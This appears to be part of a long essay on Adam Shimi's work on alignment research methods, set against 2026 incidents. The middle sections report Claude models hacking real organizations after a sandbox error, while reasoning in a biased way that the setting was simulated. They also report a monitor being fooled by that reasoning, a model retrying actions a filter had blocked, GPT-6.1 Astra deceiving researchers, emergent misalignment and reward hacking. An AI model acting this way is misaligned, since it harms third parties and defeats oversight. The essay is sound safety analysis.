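Shimi was least satisfied with this name, and the machine-learning researcher Robert Kirk asked which of two ideas he meant. One was that training and the world are so complex that interventions have unexpected results. The other was that a strong optimizer will find any route left open, so blocking only some routes is useless or pushes the system towards worse ones. Shimi answered that he meant the assumption that people can predict the result of an intervention without understanding the mechanism in detail.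 His answer covers both ideas, but the two call for different evidence, because complexity can produce surprises in any direction, while an optimizer's responses keep leading to the same goal.

### How the doubts reinforce one another

Shimi acknowledges that other fields face each of these difficulties, but he considers alignment unique because it faces all of them together and some make others worse. If there is no limit on what a system can do, a failed first attempt could do unlimited damage, so iteration is unsafe. Researchers then can't wait for direct access to the problem, because the first system that would let them study it might also cause irreversible harm. The present also becomes a poorer guide to the future if a system can exploit things that researchers left out or respond to their corrections in unexpected ways.

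The argument that there may be only one chance concerns failures that people cannot correct. It allows for any number of earlier failures that they can correct. How much it rules out therefore depends on whether the earlier failures are similar enough to the later ones for researchers to learn how to prevent the later ones.

Shimi only asks researchers to examine the assumptions, and he welcomes arguments that one of them holds. In an appendix he adds Conjecture's stronger view that all six will fail by default, so researchers must either solve the problem without them or enforce some version of them. Events since 2022 mainly test Conjecture's view, because evidence that one assumption holds would count against it, while hardly any evidence could count against a request as modest as Shimi's.

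### Access and isolation in the Claude incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests its hacking ability in exercises where the model has to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Claude was told in the instructions for these exercises that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access, and in four incidents Claude models got into the systems of real organizations.

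Anthropic judged two kinds of behaviour to be misaligned. It called one biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm. The details differed between models:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.
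- An unreleased research model tested whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It stopped once it recognized the mistake, but in most reruns it carried on.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and assumed, almost without question, that the exercise permitted the attack.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. It had examined the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in less depth.

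In this case researchers could experiment on real misbehaviour. They restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record, changed the evidence it saw and observed what it did. Stronger signs that the setting was real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of the same evidence out of context, the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system.

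These experiments corrected an earlier mistake. In July, Anthropic had reported three incidents found among 141,006 test runs and described them as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning referred to a simulation. It now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said. Researchers could read every step of Mythos 5's reasoning and still misjudge the model, so direct access to a system doesn't guarantee access to the property they care about.

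The incidents also bear on the assumption of closedness. The exercise was supposed to run in a sealed environment, but people had left the connection open, so the models did not need extraordinary ability to get out. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems was also less isolated from the models than it should have been. When researchers later ran this monitor on the Mythos 5 record, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the activity was simulated and permitted. When the reasoning was removed, it flagged about 50%.

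Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. When researchers recreated those conditions, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. In training, it had justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the situation was simulated in only about 0.025% of episodes. The two figures measure different behaviour, but they illustrate how an average over familiar situations can mislead. Shimi describes a more serious problem, because a strong optimizer would bring about unusual situations itself, whereas here people put the model into one.

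### Correcting a model and trying again

Anthropic also traced part of the problem to a training decision. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and another version without them. Employees found the second version more usable, and its slightly worse alignment scores were within the normal variation between runs, so Anthropic released that one. It now considers that choice a mistake.

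In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of the model from the middle of training and trained it on a wider range of alignment exercises. Its median score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is worst, fell from 6 to 2. The released model's median was 4. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of the runs that recreated the hacking exercise. This is ordinary iteration, and it worked to a considerable extent, though some of the lessons came only after models had attacked real organizations.

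OpenAI went through a similar cycle that summer. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

A month later OpenAI withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had also tried to deceive researchers during internal tests. About seven weeks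 after the decision, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it presents in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as a model for users' hardest projects.

In this case tests revealed the fault before release, and OpenAI could try again. But when a later model passes a test that an earlier one failed, the developers may have removed the fault or only made it harder to detect. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), agrees that this is a problem but thinks that iteration doesn't always hide faults and that a great deal depends on how developers use the test. Training a model directly on a detector's output rewards it for passing the detector's check, so the detector is more informative if developers keep it out of training and use it only as a final check.

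### Wide effects from narrow training

The clearest evidence against the "Newtonian" assumption comes from a study of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was just as insecure.

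Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a list of possible results and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising. Betley and colleagues published an expanded version of their paper in *Nature* in 2026. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that this emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to comply with harmful requests, because the fine-tuned model can still refuse such requests. It also describes later experiments in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports had similar effects on models from three other families.

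Researchers have since made the effect somewhat more predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This fits Shimi's answer to Kirk, because the obvious prediction failed and a better one required looking inside the model. It also suggests that an assumption can fail temporarily, until researchers understand the mechanism better.

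Anthropic found a related pattern in reward hacking, where a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Researchers trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat this way and put it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident. It carried out the simulated attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

All these surprises are of the complex kind that Kirk described. There is also some evidence, though less, that models keep finding new routes to the same goal. When Anthropic reran parts of the incidents with a filter that blocked dangerous actions, Mythos 5 often tried similar actions in a slightly different form, and the filter usually blocked those too. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target. Mythos 5 behaved like the cancer cells in Shimi's comparison, though its adaptations were much simpler than those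 he feared from strong optimization.

### Has the problem appeared?

One can read these cases as evidence that alignment has become an ordinary science. AI systems now deceive people and cross boundaries in ways that matter outside the laboratory, and researchers can reproduce this behaviour, test explanations for it and reduce it. Anthropic believes current training methods can probably address the specific failures it found. Carlsmith goes further and considers empirical alignment research unusually well placed among the sciences, because researchers can run experiments on a model's behaviour and internals at the speed of computers.

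The other reading focuses on failures that nobody has observed. In every case so far, people could still stop the model, repair the damage and train another. A method that works under those conditions may fail on a system that can prevent correction, and nobody can safely test this by giving such a system the chance to prevent it. Anthropic describes the incidents as "warning shots" and calls the robust alignment of extremely powerful future models an unsolved technical problem.

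Carlsmith agrees that this last experiment is off limits but doesn't think this settles the matter, because people make reliable predictions about untested cases all the time. He can be confident that his acquaintance Bob wouldn't stab him with a butcher knife, even if he has never handed Bob one. Anyone who thinks that empirical research can't justify similar confidence in an AI system has to explain why a real opportunity to take over would change its behaviour.

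Carlsmith himself recognizes one possible explanation, that an AI system might manipulate the tests. The Mythos 5 experiments give a modest sign of this difficulty, since the model was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. In the recreated incident, the newer Claude models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so researchers can't tell how often these models would do the same in a real setting. Our confidence in Bob also rests on long experience of how people behave when nobody is testing them, and we have much less such experience with AI systems.

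Carlsmith also argues that researchers could study even a superintelligent system directly, as long as it had no immediate opportunity to take over. For example, they might isolate it and only examine its internals. This would enforce a bound, one of the options Shimi listed in 2022. The Claude incidents are a reason to be cautious about relying on such a bound, because a configuration error broke the isolation of an exercise that an experienced company ran regularly. With a much more capable system, researchers might not get the chance to correct the same mistake.

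How much experiments can contribute depends on what kind of question remains, and Carlsmith distinguishes research by how people can check it. Some research can be checked by whether it improves a clear numerical measure. In what he calls normal science, experiments or formal proofs can show that an idea is wrong. Conceptual research can't be checked in either way at the time people need to judge it, so they can only think and argue about it. Relativity was abstract and a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith considers humanity's record on conceptual research fairly weak, because disagreements in fields such as philosophy and futurism tend to persist.

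Some alignment questions have moved from the conceptual group to the empirical one. Researchers once discussed deceptive models mainly in theory and can now run experiments on them. They can even partly test extrapolation. If they can check a model's answers at two levels of difficulty but not at a third, they can train it on the first level and see whether good behaviour carries over to the second. If it does, that is evidence that it would carry over to the third as well. Carlsmith warns that this doesn't work if the model is deliberately misleading its testers.

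He also expects that the overall case for a powerful system's safety will remain partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into a judgement about risk. This is close to the view of Shimi, who wanted researchers to examine every extrapolation from tested systems to more advanced ones.

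## From the argument to a research programme: analyses, Refine and interviews

Shimi soon began doing the kind of examination he was asking for. In October 2021 he published a detailed analysis of a proposal by fellow alignment researcher John Wentworth. The following year, at Conjecture, he ran a training programme and interviewed researchers about how they worked.

### Taking selection theorems apart

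Shimi compares a piece of research to a computer program that outputs knowledge. The epistemic strategy is the program's algorithm, and once someone has written it down, others can look for the step where it fails. He tried this on Wentworth's selection theorems, which are results about what kind of agent a selection process, such as natural selection or neural network training, will favour across some range of environments.

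An old result about betting shows what such a theorem looks like. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and another pays $1 if it stays dry. An agent is willing to buy or sell the first at price p and the second at price q. If both prices are $0.60, someone can sell the agent both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent loses $0.20 whatever the weather. If the prices add up to less than $1, someone can buy both tickets from the agent, and the agent again loses for certain. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The agent is safe from one only if p + q = 1, so its prices have to behave like probabilities.

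Shimi's template for this kind of research has four stages:

1. **State the hypotheses.** The researcher specifies what does the selecting, in which environments, and what must be true of the agents that survive. The selection can be a mechanism, such as natural selection, or only a criterion, such as never accepting a sure loss. The environments have to be varied enough for the selection to work. If nobody ever offers the agent both tickets, its bad prices cost it nothing.
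2. **Prove the theorem.** With a criterion, researchers tend to work backwards from the behaviour they want to derive and look for a criterion that only agents with that behaviour meet.
3. **Check that the theorem applies.** A criterion needs some real process that enforces it. Agents that accept sure losses might run out of money, for example. The real environment must also contain the situations that the proof relies on. Assuming more varied environments makes a theorem easier to prove but harder to apply, so Shimi recommends the smallest range that is still enough for the proof.
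4. **Interpret the conclusion.** The researcher works out what the theorem means for the actual system.

The betting theorem constrains only an agent's behaviour, but Wentworth also wanted theorems about its internal structure, for example that a selected agent must contain a separate model of the world. Shimi thought such results would restore some of the guarantees that science and engineering lose in alignment, because researchers would know something about how a future system works before anyone built it. Wentworth replied that this was possibly the best one-sentence summary he had seen of how the theorems would be useful.

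A theorem about internal structure can offer only probabilities, since a selection process might always hit on some improvised agent that does well without the structure. Shimi lists several ways to argue that most selected agents will have it, and pairs each with a way to attack the argument:

| Argument or check | How a critic could break it |
|---|---|
| Agents with the structure are easier to find | Show that the selection process easily finds many agents without it |
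| Agents with the structure are in the majority | Show that they are not a majority of the agents selected |
| A proposed way of sampling agents usually yields the structure | Show that the real process finds different agents from the proposed one |
| The mechanism in the theorem matches the real one | Show a difference between them that changes which agents survive |

Wentworth pointed out that these attacks are all potential experiments. A theorist who claims that training favours a certain structure can train many small networks and look for it. This was useful for the analysis because it offered ways to test a purely theoretical proposal. Wentworth's point also anticipated the later objections to Turner's counting of goals.

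Shimi had no such list for the last stage, interpretation, where he thought most attempts to apply theorems to the real world go wrong. He had interpreted theorems this way himself, but he could not describe how to check the result and left that as an open problem. In the betting example, a language model has no fixed prices for tickets, so somebody has to decide which of its answers or internal states count as prices, and the theorem doesn't specify how. Turner's later doubts about his theorems also concerned interpretation, not the proofs. Shimi's template therefore lacks a method for checking the stage where alignment researchers most need guidance, although it is detailed about the work that mathematicians already know how to check.

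That month he published a companion analysis of an argument about trade-offs between an AI system's safety and its capabilities. The analysis extended the approach from theorems to informal reasoning.

### Matching methods to circumstances

Conjecture announced itself in April 2022 as a venture-backed London start-up. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded it to scale up alignment research. Shimi joined early and later led its epistemology team, which studied how researchers produce knowledge.

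In August, Shimi wrote in a post for Conjecture, *No One-Size-Fit-All Epistemic Strategy*, that a strategy could work in one field and fail in another, depending on the problems each field faces. He complained that the best-known philosophers of science had looked for a few simple rules that would hold everywhere. Karl Popper had falsification and Thomas Kuhn had paradigms, the shared frameworks within which scientists normally work. Even Paul Feyerabend, who denied that science had any fixed method, seemed to Shimi to generalize too much.

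His example is the physicist Anthony Zee's "dull function" hypothesis, a rule for guessing how one quantity depends on another. Physicists can assume that the function is simple, such as a constant or an exponential. A pendulum shows how well this works. The units imply that the time of one full swing back and forth is √(l/g) multiplied by some function of the starting angle, where l is the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. The dull guess is that this function is a constant. For small swings it is almost exactly 2π, and even for a pendulum released from horizontal, the true time is only about 18% longer than 2π√(l/g).

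The functions behind advanced machine-learning tasks or social processes can be far more complicated, so nobody should expect the same luck with them. Shimi concludes that physicists have succeeded partly because their problems are easy, so physics is a poor model for science in general.

One reader thought Shimi had been unfair to Kuhn, who described how change happens once a field has a dominant paradigm but also recognized an earlier period in which several compete. The reader placed alignment in that earlier period. This is a reasonable defence of Kuhn, but it doesn't undermine Shimi's main point, because researchers can know that their field has no dominant paradigm yet without knowing which methods to try.

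The post also improves on Shimi's 2021 advice to use every strategy researchers could get away with. He now wanted a toolbox that described the circumstances in which each strategy works. He said that nobody had good descriptions of this kind and that he hoped to produce them at Conjecture.

### Interviews and "methodological therapy"

To find out what help researchers needed, the epistemology team interviewed Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy, Evan Hubinger, Abram Demski and Steve Byrnes, along with colleagues at Conjecture and participants in its training programme. In *Methodological Therapy* (2022), Shimi reports that the interviewees often named four activities as difficult and demanding. They mentioned running experiments most often, followed by formalizing intuitions, unifying separate insights and proving theorems.

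The obvious response would be to make these activities faster. Shimi's team suspected that researchers could sometimes do without them, and gave a historical case for each:

- Einstein developed relativity without new experiments, by drawing on known laws of physics.
- Michael Faraday discovered the main principles of electromagnetism without formal mathematics, through careful experiments and by picturing lines of force.
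- The makers of the International Temperature Scale did not find one unifying account of temperature. They joined 14 scales and ranges with complicated polynomials.
- Complexity theorists gathered evidence that P differs from NP without a proof, by connecting the question to many other problems.

Shimi singles out approximation for the last case. In one problem, each condition on a list specifies a value, true or false, for each of three statements, and is satisfied if at least one of them has its specified value. An efficient algorithm can always satisfy at least seven eighths of the conditions. In the 1990s Johan Håstad proved that if an efficient algorithm could guarantee to beat that fraction by any fixed margin, even if only on lists where all the conditions can be satisfied together, P would equal NP. If P did equal NP, it would be a strange coincidence that known algorithms stopped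 at exactly that fraction.

According to Shimi, researchers persist with laborious activities they don't need because of a "cached methodology", a habit about how research must proceed that people follow without asking whether it fits the case. For example, someone may believe that the only way to learn whether a statement is true is to prove it. Such habits usually begin as good advice, but they cause problems when people forget that the advice applies only under certain conditions. Many young sciences copied physics in this way. A researcher who thinks of experiments only as tests of a finished hypothesis may likewise overlook their use in finding one.

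Bachelard compared the correction of such habits to psychoanalysis, hence the "therapy" in Shimi's title. The team would ask researchers what they were trying to find out and which habits they followed, then look for past scientists who had reached similar aims by other means. It would also ask what purpose each habit served and what harm removing it might do. Shimi expected partial answers to help within the 5 to 15 years he thought might be available.

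A reader with a doctorate in physics objected that every historical case uses at least one of the four activities. Faraday ran experiments, and Håstad's result is a theorem, so the cases could equally be evidence that the activities matter. The reader added that physicists divide the labour, so a theorist who runs no experiments still depends on people who do. Shimi replied that he had only meant to attack the belief that a scientist must always do one particular activity. The two largely agreed on this, but it is a much weaker claim than the post had seemed to make. Even if no single activity is always needed, the interviewees may still have needed the ones they found burdensome.

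The same reader also offered a different explanation for cached methodologies. As a doctoral student, they adopted their supervisor's methods to get started. They wanted to examine the assumptions behind those methods, but the pressure to keep publishing left too little time. If that experience is common, researchers may already know they rely on unexamined habits, and more time or different incentives would help them more than therapy.

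Another reader warned that replacing one method could cause friction, because the rest of a researcher's work has usually adapted to it. The reader suggested experimenting on newcomers first, since less would be lost if an attempt failed. Shimi agreed that replacing methods outright was premature. He wanted to begin by showing researchers their habits and some alternatives, and planned a trial with Conjecture's interpretability team and the participants in its training programme. The post describes no researcher whose work the therapy had improved, so it is best read as a proposal.

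### Refine

The training programme, Refine, ran for one cohort in 2022. Shimi wanted more people like Wentworth, Kosoy and Hubinger, who had each developed their own approach to alignment. Most programmes taught newcomers to contribute to existing approaches, but Refine looked for resourceful people with unusual ways of thinking and encouraged them to form research agendas radically different from existing ones. Refine was the most direct test of Shimi's pluralism, because a field can't draw on many methods unless somebody develops them.

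In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scored Refine's result 0 out of 5. Two of the five participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still working out an agenda, a fourth had found a neglected opportunity to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

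The programme did have other benefits. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum and met many researchers. All of them said they would highly recommend it and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had gained a deep understanding of the problem. However, some participants already worked in the field, and other researchers gave negative feedback.

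Shimi blamed the failure on how he had run the programme. He had advertised mainly in online effective altruist and rationalist communities, which many alignment researchers already came from, so he was unlikely to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. He had also not selected strictly enough for people who could cope with the emotional and financial strain of independent research, generate their own ideas and learn from mistakes. Once the programme began, participants mostly discussed two of his frameworks, one of them the six assumptions, and received feedback on their ideas. He now thought they should have started with an overview of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in accounts of the alignment problem.

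He had also come to doubt Refine's aim of training people to find new directions, because it left the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. He thought this could make sense if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own. But he did have a plan, and considered himself worse at building the field than almost anyone else who was doing it. Other programmes had also grown since he conceived Refine, including SERI MATS, which pairs each newcomer with an established researcher. Shimi had given its organizers some of his material on the history of science. Conjecture did not plan a second Refine cohort.

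A score taken a few weeks after one cohort of five people is weak evidence about the idea. Original research agendas can take years to develop, and when a reader asked how well other programmes had produced conceptual researchers, Shimi knew of no figures for comparison. The results are still informative. Participants spent much of their time on Shimi's account of why ordinary methods fail in alignment, and according to several researchers they came to understand the problem well, but none had produced a radically new approach by the end. Knowing which assumptions to doubt may prepare people well to find new methods, but they still have to find those methods themselves.

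### Conjecture's verdict

In a November 2022 retrospective on its first eight months, Conjecture (2022) judged that most of its work had made no meaningful progress on alignment. It credited the epistemology team with clarifying the company's strategy and taking on questions that few others were asking, but concluded that this work had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it".

Conjecture was just as critical of its other projects. Its interpretability researchers had proposed a new basic unit for describing neural networks, and the company called the practical usefulness of that result negligible. It was looking for results that obviously worked, and hardly any alignment research met that standard at the time. Its verdict on epistemology therefore doesn't show that the alternatives were a better use of effort, but it does count against the hope in *Methodological Therapy*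 that better models of how knowledge is produced would soon speed up alignment research.

Conjecture still believed that the field needed a large portfolio of different approaches, but it announced that, because money was limited, it would concentrate on one unifying agenda that included epistemology. When Shimi advised using many strategies, he mostly left out their cost. A small organization that follows his advice may end up with several projects that each have too few staff to succeed, so the advice suits a whole field better than a single team.

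Conjecture also replaced long projects with much shorter cycles of trying something and adjusting, and reported that its interpretability team had learned more in the latest two months than in the first six. The change is consistent with Shimi's warning about iteration. A failed interpretability experiment on an ordinary model takes up only a few weeks, so researchers can iterate quickly on their own ideas even if they can't safely iterate on the systems those ideas are meant for.

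### Regularities, and a move into policy

Shimi kept writing about methods on a blog he eventually named For Methods, in answer to Feyerabend's book *Against Method*. Feyerabend argued that the only principle that holds in every situation is "anything goes". Shimi agrees that methods are too varied for any simple formula, but thinks a theory could still explain why each one works.

He sets out the beginnings of one in *A Methodologist's Apology*, where "apology" means a defence. The idea, which he had sketched earlier in *My model of epistemology*, is that the world is too complicated for people to calculate most things directly, so they succeed by taking shortcuts. A shortcut works only if the world has some structure that makes it possible, and Shimi calls such structures epistemic regularities. Cooks, for example, can usually follow a recipe without scales because most dishes turn out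 well over a range of quantities, but the same habit often ruins a cake. Shimi drew on the philosopher Mark Wilson's *Physics Avoidance* (2017), which describes how scientists avoid calculations they could never complete.

On this account, methods work because they exploit regularities, and they fail in new fields that lack those regularities. Problems stay open when people haven't found a regularity they know how to use. The dull function hypothesis fits this account because it depends on most physical relationships being smooth. The account also offers an explanation for why brilliant physicists so often make no progress in social science, medicine or alignment, which had puzzled Shimi.

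He borrows the term "citrus advice" from the software engineer Jimmy Koppel to show what understanding a regularity would add. In the 18th century James Lind showed that citrus fruit cured scurvy, and the Royal Navy began giving its sailors lemon juice, though nobody knew why it worked. In the 19th century the navy switched to limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and members of polar expeditions were still dying of the disease in 1910. Advice to eat citrus needs a long list of exceptions about the type of fruit and how to store the juice, all of which vitamin C explains. A training method that makes today's AI models more honest is citrus advice until researchers know what the method depends on and can check whether a more advanced system will have it.

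The account risks being circular. If a regularity is whatever allows a method to work, then methods fail without one by definition. The vitamin C example avoids this because a chemist can measure vitamin C in lime juice before any sailor falls ill. For alignment, someone would have to name the property that a method relies on and find a way to check for it in a new system before trusting the method there. Shimi acknowledges that he is far from a full theory, and so far his regularities mostly explain known successes and failures.

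In the same essay he writes that alignment "has made next to no progress in ten years". The claim is too harsh if progress includes reducing known faults in existing models, as Anthropic did in its experiments with Mythos 5. It is easier to defend if progress means knowing how to align a system that people could no longer correct, which was the problem Shimi had in mind in 2021.

His work has since moved towards policy. He co-wrote *The Compendium* with Leahy, Alfour, Chris Scammell and Andrea Miotti. It collects their main arguments about the race to build AGI and how to avoid a catastrophe. One early reader found it a good overview but saw no detailed argument that AGI would lead to human extinction. The group replied that others, mostly very technical readers, had also wanted more detail, and that it was improving those arguments.

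ControlAI's *About Us* page lists Shimi as a policy researcher. Miotti founded the non-profit, which drafts bills for Britain and the United States and tries to persuade politicians to reduce the risks from AI. It holds that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more powerful than people, and that attempts to build it would put humanity at risk of extinction. In 2021 Shimi asked how researchers could solve the problem before such systems arrived. In policy work he can also try to influence whether and when they arrive.
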